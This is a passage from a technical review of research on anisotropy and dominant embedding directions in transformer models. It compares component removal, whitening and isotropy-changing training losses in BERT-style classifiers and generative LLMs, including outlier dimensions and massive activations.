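Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, removed dominant components from the token vectors of pretrained models in two ways. They first applied All-but-the-Top to all token vectors together. In the second method, they grouped nearby token vectors into clusters, then subtracted each cluster's mean and removed its top components. They then averaged the token vectors of each sentence, scored pairs of sentences by cosine similarity, and correlated the scores with human ratings. In a separate test on BERT, they trained a small neural classifier on the edited vectors without changing BERT itself.

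The similarity figures below are rank correlations (times 100), averaged here from the published scores.

| Test | Unedited | Removal from all tokens together | Removal by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, BERT (seven datasets) | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| Similarity, RoBERTa (seven datasets) | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Classification, BERT (six tasks) | 61.2 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

Removing the dominant components from all tokens together raised BERT's score by 7.6 points on similarity tasks but by only 0.9 on classification tasks. On SST2, the film-review task, this raised accuracy from 80.1% to 80.2%, while removal by cluster raised it to 82.5%. Accuracy did not fall on any classification task.

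Rajaee and Pilehvar removed many more components than PuRe does: 15 from BERT and 25 from RoBERTa, or 12 from each of 27 clusters. They chose these numbers using a similarity dataset, which may partly explain why classification accuracy improved less.

In clusters of punctuation marks and common words such as "the", the removed directions encoded the structure of the surrounding sentence, so full stops in similarly structured sentences had similar representations even if the sentences had unrelated meanings. For verbs, the directions mainly encoded tense. In BERT, before removal, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were 14.2 apart on average, while two uses with the same meaning in different tenses were 14.9 apart. After removal, the distances were 10.5 and 10.3, so uses with the same meaning were slightly closer than uses in the same tense.

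The score on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, rose from 38.0 to 40.7 when dominant components were removed by cluster. A grammar test might need information about sentence structure and tense more than a test of meaning does, but the remaining directions evidently contained enough grammatical information for this task.

### Rescaling directions instead of deleting them

Z-scoring, a simpler relative of whitening, subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, without first rotating the data onto the principal components. It reduces an outlier dimension's variance to match the others, but a dominant component that runs diagonally stays dominant. The diagonal set from earlier keeps its shape, because both coordinates have variance 26 and are divided by the same number.

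In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) compared z-scoring with All-but-the-Top on every layer of four models. They made one vector per word by averaging the word's vectors over 50 to 200 sentences, then trained a recurrent network on the averaged vectors for six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. Five are classification tasks, and the sixth, STS-B, involves rating similarity. The table gives last-layer results, with averages calculated from the published scores.

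| Last layer of | Six tasks: unedited | Removal | Z-scoring | SST2: unedited | Removal | Z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.1 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa | 70.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| XLNet | 70.2 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

On average, removing dominant components improved accuracy for all three models, and z-scoring improved it more. Accuracy with the three models' last layers differed by five points before z-scoring and by almost nothing after it. The layers therefore contained about the same useful information, but the recurrent network could not easily use it when a few coordinates were far larger than the others. A trained network can in principle rescale its inputs, but very uneven inputs make training harder.

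Accuracy improved least on SST2. Sajjad and colleagues describe the differences as within one point and not significant, although z-scoring added 2.5 points in RoBERTa's last layer.

Removing the dominant components from XLNet's eleventh layer lowered the six-task average from 72.8 to 65.3 and the STS-B correlation from 0.75 to 0.54. This is a clear exception to their statement that removal gave comparable or better results than no editing. Z-scoring the same layer instead raised the average to 77.7. Either the deleted components contained information needed for the tasks, or the remaining coordinates were still too uneven for the network to train well.

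The gains were larger on eleven tests of word similarity and analogy, which mostly compare vectors directly. BERT's last-layer average rose from 0.53 to 0.60 with z-scoring and 0.62 with removal. XLNet's rose from 0.46 to 0.65 with z-scoring, but only to 0.56 with removal. Removing components is therefore not always the best option, even when the task depends on cosines.

This study extracted a single static vector per word from BERT, which discards the context that a transformer adds, so its results don't cover the representations that a fine-tuned classifier uses. There is less evidence on whitening in fine-tuned models. Rudman and Eickhoff describe a 2020 method called Isotropic Batch Normalization, which partly whitens BERT's final representation just before the classifier, and report that it improved performance on several GLUE tasks only minimally.

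### Why similarity scores gain so much

A few very large coordinates can determine a cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested whether this explains the poor similarity scores of some models. The study left the vectors alone and changed the way of comparing them, using 19 encoders, 19 formulas and seven datasets. (Its "encoders" include decoder models that produce text vectors.)

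In nine encoders, a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. For these, comparing two vectors by the rank order of their coordinates instead of by cosine similarity raised the correlation with the correct answers by 0.053. Using ranks limits the influence of a very large coordinate because only its position in the order counts. In the other ten encoders, the best alternative to cosine similarity raised the correlation by 0.001.

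The rank-based formula used the same vectors as cosine, so the vectors contained the information about meaning and cosine had obscured it. When Parupudi deleted the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost in the nine crowded encoders, and the other formulas lost nearly all of their advantage. Deletion changed little in the ten well-spread encoders.

Training usually determines whether an encoder's embeddings are crowded together or well spread, and most models trained to produce good cosine similarities are well spread. But E5-Mistral had such training and was still crowded, while multilingual BERT had none and was well spread. In both cases, the effect of deleting the dominant directions matched the model's geometry rather than its training. Parupudi notes that deletion also removes whatever else those directions contain, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.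 Still, the result fits BERT's large gains on similarity tasks and small gains on classification, because distorted cosines affect a trained classifier less.

### What changes after fine-tuning

The difference between cosines and trained classifiers can't be the whole explanation, because removal can also lower a score based on cosine. In Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, the same two researchers edited BERT and RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning them on STS-B. They scored sentence pairs by cosine both times:

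| Model | Unedited | Mean subtracted | Mean and top 12 components removed | Removal by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 54.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 34.0 | 37.7 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 61.0 |

Removing the top 12 components raised pretrained BERT's score by 15 points but lowered the fine-tuned version's by more than two. Both models became more isotropic, and in fine-tuned BERT the partition ratio, a measure of isotropy, rose from 0.004 to 0.22. Removing components cluster by cluster lowered scores the most, partly because subtracting a separate mean from each cluster had already lowered them by more than four points.

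Fine-tuning had adjusted the vectors until their cosines matched the human ratings. The dominant directions, an accident of pretraining that had distorted the cosine, became part of how the model did the task. In plots of the vectors, common and rare words no longer formed separate regions after fine-tuning. Because PuRe works on fine-tuned models, this weakens its premise that dominant components mostly hold shared content such as word frequency.

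The strongest directions matter more than the average direction, but much of the same information is available elsewhere in the vector, so Rajaee and Pilehvar overstate the case when they conclude that the top directions carry essential knowledge about the task. They tested this by deleting the 700 weakest of BERT's 768 directions. The model still scored 82.9, so the remaining 68 were almost enough, but so were the 756 left after deleting the top 12. In RoBERTa, deleting the 12 strongest directions lowered the score by 1.4 points, while deleting the 700 weakest lowered it by 2.5.

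That redundancy could help explain why PuRe lowers clean accuracy by only 1.7 points on average. A model that already has copies of the useful information in other directions does not need to change much when trained with one direction missing.

### Training for more isotropy

Researchers can also change the training loss so that the model learns vectors spread more evenly across directions (greater isotropy), instead of editing the vectors after training. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods of increasing isotropy on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each combination of method and model was fine-tuned three times on the GLUE tasks.

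The first method was Gao and colleagues' penalty on cosines. The second, spectrum control, penalises singular values that stray from a slowly falling curve. In one version, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(\sigma_k - c\,e^{-bk^{\gamma}}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$th singular value and the other constants set the shape of the curve and the strength of the penalty. The third method trains an additional network, called a flow model, to map the representations onto an evenly spread Gaussian cloud. It made each training epoch take about four times as long, so they tried it only on BERT.

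| BERT on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Cosine penalty | Spectrum control | Flow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| MRPC | 88.8 | 88.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| CoLA | 53.2 | 46.9 | 0 | 51.2 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 88.8 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 81.0 | 81.2 | 62.4 | 80.7 |

Across all three models, only two of about 100 comparisons showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. Ding and colleagues advise against raising isotropy to improve accuracy, and these results support that advice.

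They also infer that performance falls as isotropy rises, but the GLUE evidence for this is weaker than it looks because it depends on spectrum control, which in some cases stopped the model from learning at all. The zero on CoLA comes from a model that gave every sentence the same label. The MRPC score was 81.22 in every run for all three models, which suggests the same failure.

The isotropy figures also describe the output weights rather than the representations. These weights form a matrix that turns a hidden representation into a score for each label, so on a task with two labels it should have only two rows. The matrix's partition ratio rose to 1.00 in the failed models, but this ratio also approaches 1 when vectors shrink towards zero. Spectrum control may therefore have shrunk the classifier's weights until it could no longer distinguish the labels.

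Another problem is that the published measurements for ordinary BERT on SST2 are inconsistent. The table lists the smallest value of $Z$ as 91% of the largest, so the relative standard deviation of $Z$ could be at most about 5%, but the same table gives 40%.

Translation provides a better test because the output weights cover a whole vocabulary and the models still learned. Spectrum control raised the partition ratio of a multilingual translation model from about 0.88 to 1.00, but the model's BLEU score fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.2 for German to English. Forcing the output weights to be isotropic was harmful here, but it is a much stronger intervention than removing one component and acts on a different part of the model.

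### A penalty that can raise or lower isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff's method, I-STAR, can push a model in either direction, so it gives a more direct test of whether isotropy helps. It adds one term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star\right)$$

The loss falls as the space becomes more isotropic if $\lambda$ is positive, or less isotropic if $\lambda$ is negative.

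IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that works on the small batches of text used in training. It combines the covariance matrix of the batch with one computed from 250,000 token vectors:

$$\Sigma = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_{\text{batch}} + \zeta\,\Sigma_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $\zeta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the larger sample gets. I-STAR recalculates the large-sample matrix after every epoch and applies the penalty to the token vectors of all layers together.

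Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on nine tasks with five random seeds each. They tried the cosine penalty for comparison. The table averages their results across the nine tasks, combining accuracies with other scores out of 100.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Cosine penalty | I-STAR with negative $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.2 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
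| ALBERT | 80.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| DistilBERT | 75.2 | 74.8 | 75.4 |

Lowering isotropy improved scores for 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all 27 was about 0.35 points. BERT's accuracy on SST2 rose from 92.40% to 92.65%. Gains this small could come from tuning, because Rudman and Eickhoff chose the best of 24 settings of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ for each combination, while the ordinary models had no such settings.

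The sign of $\lambda$ is stronger evidence than the size of the gain. The search covered equal numbers of positive and negative values, and the best one was negative in all 27 cases, which would be extremely unlikely if the sign made no difference. In the paper's plots, scores also tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on RTE (another test of whether one sentence follows from another), STS-B and SQuAD (a question-answering task). ALBERT showed no strong relationship on MRPC or CoLA.

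These results still do not test what PuRe does, because PuRe operates on the final layer, which I-STAR never made isotropic. Even with a positive $\lambda$, I-STAR's penalty mainly changed the early layers and left the later ones highly anisotropic.

The cosine penalty is closer to PuRe, because both mainly target angles. In these experiments it moved the mean of the vectors towards zero but left their variance uneven. After training on SST2, the final layers had IsoScore* values between 0.004 and 0.007. Making angles more uniform did not improve accuracy either. The penalty lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.3 points on average, with the largest single drop in ALBERT on RTE (71.3% to 66.0%).

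### Spreading texts out within each class

Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the Longest*, report that they lowered anisotropy and improved accuracy at the same time. Their penalty starts by connecting the text vectors in a training batch with the shortest possible network of links. It keeps the links that seem to reflect real structure and divides each length $l_i$ by their total to get a share $p_i$. It then rewards a high entropy,

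$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is greatest when all the links are equally long. Because they apply the penalty to each class separately, it spreads out texts with the same label without pulling the classes together.

BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on MRPC and CoLA, five times each. The last two columns of the table show the share of variance explained by the top principal component after the mean is subtracted.

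| Model and task | Score, ordinary | Score, with penalty | Top component, ordinary | Top component, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 0.892 | 0.889 | 73% | 48% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.908 | 0.911 | 83% | 61% |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.575 | 0.588 | 66% | 47% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.608 | 0.609 | 70% | 51% |

The penalty clearly made the representation space more even, but only BERT's gain on CoLA was well outside the variation between runs. BERT got slightly worse on MRPC. These results are evidence that greatly reducing anisotropy need not harm a classifier, but weaker evidence that it helps.

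The results in "Shrink the Longest" don't directly contradict those for I-STAR. The penalty in "Shrink the Longest" acts only on the final layer and only within classes, whereas I-STAR acts on all layers and ignores labels. The top component also still holds about half of the variance after the "Shrink the Longest" penalty is applied.

Without the penalty, the top component's share grew during fine-tuning. Kudrjashov and colleagues suggest that this component partly lines up with the direction that separates the two classes. If so, deleting the component from a finished classifier would remove much of the information the classifier uses to choose a label.

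### When a dominant direction holds the label

To see how removal and whitening differ in this case, suppose that texts have 768-dimensional vectors and come in two equally common classes. Within each class, the variance is 1 in every direction, but the class averages lie at 10 and −10 along one axis, which gives that axis a total variance of 101.

| Treatment | IsoScore | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Average cosine, same class | Average cosine, different classes |
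|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | Nearly 100% | About 0.12 | About −0.12 |
| Remove the top component | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Whiten | 1 | Nearly 100% | About 0.001 | About −0.001 |

Removing the dominant component and whitening both make the space perfectly isotropic. Removal makes the classifier useless because it discards the direction that separates the classes. Whitening only shrinks that direction, so a linear classifier can still separate them. But a search based on cosine similarity can no longer find the classes, because that direction now counts no more than any of the other 767.

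Rudman and Eickhoff cite a mathematical argument that isotropy is incompatible with the clusters that a good classifier needs. The example suggests more narrowly that methods comparing distances or angles cannot detect clusters under strict isotropy, but a linear classifier may be able to separate them. Strict isotropy could still make training harder, because the classifier has to find one useful direction among many that look equally important.

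If the dominant axis encoded only word frequency instead of the label, the results for similarity would reverse. Removing or whitening the axis would let cosine similarity reflect meaning, as in the pretrained models, while a good classifier would already give it little weight.

PuRe may avoid this loss because it computes a new direction for each text and trains the model with the removal in place. To measure how much the training matters, one could remove each text's top component in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, without further training, and record the model's clean accuracy. If accuracy fell by much more than PuRe's 1.7 points, that would mean that the removed direction normally helps to predict the label and that PuRe's training makes up for its removal.

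## Effects on generative language models

A classifier needs only enough information to choose between a few labels, while a generative model must choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A direction that contributes nothing to classification may therefore be essential for generating text. In some trained models, setting as few as two large values to zero destroys the ability to predict text, though the same edit hardly affects others. Models trained in ways that prevent these large values from forming often perform as well as ordinary ones.

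Most of these experiments measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The experiments mostly delete single coordinates rather than principal components, but they are still relevant to component removal because a coordinate that is far larger than the rest will dominate the strongest component.

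### Outlier dimensions

The last step in each BERT layer multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found two coordinates in BERT-base whose factor and constant were both extreme in at least half of the layers. Setting both numbers to zero for these coordinates in all twelve layers changed only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, and perplexity from 10 to 93. Doing the same to two random coordinates raised the loss by 0.01. Zeroing the two extreme coordinates in only the last two layers raised the loss to 2.67, so most of the damage came from earlier layers.

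In the 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2, disabling the most influential coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six coordinates together multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs. Removing the two outliers reduced accuracy on MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates did not change it. The size of the outlier coordinates correlated with how often a token occurs in the pretraining text. When the outliers were removed, attention no longer concentrated on punctuation and special tokens, and BERT predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom.

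Frequency can't be the whole explanation. One of the two coordinates mattered most in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with frequency was strongest, but the other mattered most for masked words in the last layers, where its correlation was weaker.

The damage also depends on when the deletion happens. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outliers after fine-tuning BERT models, scores on nine tests fell by 21.8 points on average (calculated from their table). When they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, the average loss was 1.5 points. The second procedure resembles PuRe's, but BERT's ability to relearn a classification task doesn't show that a model can relearn to write.

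Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found similar outliers in models of several billion parameters. When they set at most seven of these outlier coordinates to zero just before the hidden representations entered the attention step, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, and perplexity rose to between 7 and 11 times its original value. Setting seven random coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 0.1%.

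### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes extreme values, called massive activations, that appear at only a few tokens in a text, whereas an outlier dimension is large for most tokens. The paper defines a massive activation as a value that is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size of the values around it. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

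Sun, Chen and colleagues edited these values once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model normally. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tests of reading, reasoning and common sense.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B (layer 2): perplexity | Accuracy | Llama 2 13B (layer 4): perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
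| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

The edit changed at most four values per text in the smaller model and two in the larger one. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but hardly at all on how those values vary between texts.

Before each attention or feed-forward step, a Llama model rescales every token's vector to a fixed length, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B if we ignore learned scale factors. In some tokens, two massive coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507. Rescaling turns them into 55 and −33, and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. The token then enters every later step as nearly the same vector, whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes such tokens as implicit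 parameters of the model. Zeroing the two coordinates removes this nearly constant vector, and rescaling then makes the remaining coordinates roughly a hundred times larger than they would otherwise be.

Attention weights sum to one, so an attention head must assign its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. In Llama 2 7B, most of the weight from the third layer onwards goes to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks. These tokens add nearly the same vector to the output at every position, and attention depends on this constant.

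*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the outliers adjust the strength of attention according to context rather than acting as a fixed bias. The two accounts are compatible, because an attention sink with constant contents can still receive more weight in some contexts than in others.

These measurements suggest that applying PuRe's operation in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B would nearly repeat the experiment that destroyed the model. The first token's vector has a squared length of nearly 9 million, while an ordinary token's is probably about 1,000 or less, judging from the published magnitudes. In a 20-token sentence, the top uncentred component, which PuRe removes, would therefore hold more than 99% of the total squared length and point almost exactly along the massive activations. Subtracting the average token vector first wouldn't help, because it would remove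 only a small part of the spike from the first token and give every ordinary token a large false value of the opposite sign.

### Models that tolerate the deletion

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models and found that some lose almost no performance. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
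|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

The deletion badly damaged the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but not the smaller or the larger version, so size doesn't explain the differences between models. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail, only a weak tendency for deletion to do more harm when massive activations appear abruptly in the early layers, stay constant and vanish abruptly near the end. Anyone removing a dominant direction from a particular model would therefore have to test that model.

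Replacing the massive activations with averages was again almost harmless. Owen and colleagues computed one average for the start of a text and another for later positions. A method that kept these averages and deleted only the variation around them would therefore be much safer than plain removal, but it would do very little, because massive activations hardly vary.

### The last layer of a decoder

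PuRe acts on the final layer, where massive activations are usually no longer present. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add these extreme values, which persist because each block adds its output to the existing vector. One or more late blocks then cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

The final layer also has outliers. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight decoder models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token. They then zeroed the final-layer coordinates that were extreme in at least half of the passages.

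| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outliers raised the scores of very common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed everything except the 36 outliers in Pythia, the model predicted "the" for about 15,000 of the 50,000 passages. When they zeroed only the outliers, it predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

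Puccetti and colleagues saw the opposite in BERT, which favoured common words more strongly without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. The choice of layers may also matter, since Puccetti and colleagues edited every layer, while Macocco and colleagues edited only the last.

The result matters for PuRe's premise that dominant components mostly hold information such as word frequency. Word frequency is valuable for predicting text, because "the" and "a" alone were the correct answer in 7.5% of the passages, though it may well be useless for deciding whether a review is positive. Removing three components from a Qwen2.5 classifier lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, but this is little evidence of how a similar removal would affect the text Qwen generates.

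The algebra shows which part of the loss a generator could recover. A decoder scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the last hidden representation $h$ by an output matrix $W$. Removing a direction $v$ of length one gives

$$W\left(h - (h \cdot v)\,v\right) = Wh - (h \cdot v)\,Wv$$

If $h \cdot v$ were the same in every context, removal would shift each token's score by its own fixed amount, and adding a fixed bias for each token would undo the shift. In real models, these biases would only partly restore the scores. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of many outlier coordinates rise or fall with the frequency of the token the model predicts, so they also carry information about the context.

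### Models trained without massive activations

A model may need a feature after training but still perform well if trained without it. If massive activations act as constants for attention, a model given those constants directly should not need massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value, not tied to any token, in each attention head. The trained model had no massive activations and reached the same loss as an ordinary GPT-2.

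This remedy worked less well elsewhere. Owen and colleagues confirmed that it shrinks massive activations in GPT-2, but throughout training their version scored lower than the ordinary model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with several different remedies. The accuracies are averages over common-sense, question-answering and reasoning tests.

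| Change to the model | Largest activation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 50.3 |
| Learned keys and values | 1,512 | 49.6 |
| Normalisation replaced with a squashing function | 47 | 49.9 |
| Weights rescaled during training | 235 | 52.5 |
| Learned keys and values, weights rescaled | 158 | 52.0 |
| Normalisation replaced, weights rescaled | 45 | 50.3 |

The last two versions had no massive activations by the standard definition and matched or beat the ordinary model. The gain seems to come from rescaling the weights, not from the absence of massive activations. The version with only rescaling had the highest accuracy, even though its largest activation was still more than 1,000 times the median.

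In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues instead added a gate that can reduce each attention head's output, so a head with no useful output no longer needs a sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which reviews their results, the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. On a test of long-context skills with texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Because the model has 15 billion parameters, these results are the strongest evidence here that a fairly large generator doesn't need massive activations.

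A gate that all heads shared also reduced the massive activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token, so massive activations and attention sinks are separable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same conclusion and report suppressing either one in training without making the model worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations form because sinks receive very large training signals, and a token with a long vector passes on less of that signal through normalisation. This is supported by a change that weakened the signal, which removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

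*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer and masks them only partly in models that are already trained, either with no further training or during fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, masking did better than adding gates on five knowledge and reasoning tests in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The comparison puts gating at a disadvantage, because Qiu and colleagues designed it for models that use it from the start of pretraining.

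A model without massive activations can still have dominant directions. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, yet the larger OLMo 2 13B lost 11 points of accuracy when Macocco and colleagues zeroed its last-layer outliers. The training methods above remove one obstacle to editing the middle layers, but there is no evidence that they make it safe to delete a component from the last layer.

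### Whether geometry predicts performance

If uneven representations made generators worse, models with more even representations should predict text better. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small decoder models, with 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the learning rate and the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero).

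Their main measure was the effective rank of the output matrix $W$. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are its singular values and $p_k$ is each one's share of their sum, the effective rank is

$$R(W) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

They divide this by the largest possible value, so that 1 means perfectly even. This measure is more lenient than IsoScore. The diagonal set of four vectors from the first section scores 0.78 on it but only 0.08 on IsoScore, because effective rank uses singular values and IsoScore uses their squares.

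The best models usually had a high effective rank, but among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5, effective rank ranged from 10% to 80% of the maximum. Training choices explained much of the variation. Larger batches steadily raised effective rank, while the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Weaker weight decay lowered effective rank, yet the smallest models predicted text best with weak decay.

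Earlier work had attributed the late-training rise in loss in small Pythia models to low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same design as the Pythia model of that size, and neither its loss nor its effective rank deteriorated. A version trained with smaller batches on less text had a much lower effective rank but still showed no late rise in loss, so low rank is not enough to cause the rise.

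Average cosine similarity and the partition ratio were no better at predicting performance. However, the 4-million-parameter models with the lowest effective rank lost the most accuracy after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

The controlled design makes this better evidence than comparisons between published models, but all the models were tiny by current standards. The study also focuses on the output matrix, whereas PuRe operates on the final hidden representations. These varied much less between the models, so any link with performance would have been harder to detect.

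### Spreading tokens apart during training

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* that more even representations do help. They measured the cosine similarity between the token representations of a single text at each layer. In small models such as GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, the representations became more alike with depth, while in the larger GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B the trend was weaker or reversed. Four models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks showed the same pattern, so other differences between published models can't fully explain it.

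The main measure is the rank correlation between depth and average cosine, which measures whether tokens become more alike from layer to layer, not how alike they are. A model with an average cosine of 0.9 in every layer would show no trend, so it would not count as condensed. Liu and colleagues say that the average cosine in the last few layers also falls with model size, but less clearly.

They then added a dispersion loss to the training objective, which is lower when the tokens of a text point in different directions:

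$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of tokens $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. The training loss is the usual next-token prediction loss plus 0.1 times this penalty, which covers all layers.

The first experiment further trained pretrained models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds. The scores are averages over ten language tests.

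| Model | Before | After ordinary training | After training with dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The gain over ordinary training was between 0.7 and 1.5 points for all four models, larger than the variation between seeds. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the chosen settings gave the best average on the same ten tests in GPT-2. The other six settings still beat ordinary training by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

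Greater dispersion may not be the only reason for the gain. Periodically resetting the token embeddings, a method designed for another purpose, raised GPT-2's average to 35.36 and Qwen3-0.6B's to 46.79. Part of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing training in a way that prevents overfitting to the small Wikipedia dataset.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. With the loss, the average score across ten tests rose from 34.84 to 36.01. Scores improved on six tests and fell on four. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and where the score rose by 7.4 points. The other nine scores rose by only 0.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment, so that smaller gain could be due to chance.

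Like PuRe, the dispersion loss acts on the alignment between tokens in one text, but the model can keep any alignment that lowers its prediction loss by more than the penalty. The results suggest that small generative models can learn more evenly spread representations without losing capability, and perhaps gain some. They don't suggest that the shared direction could be safely deleted after training.

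### What the leading components contain

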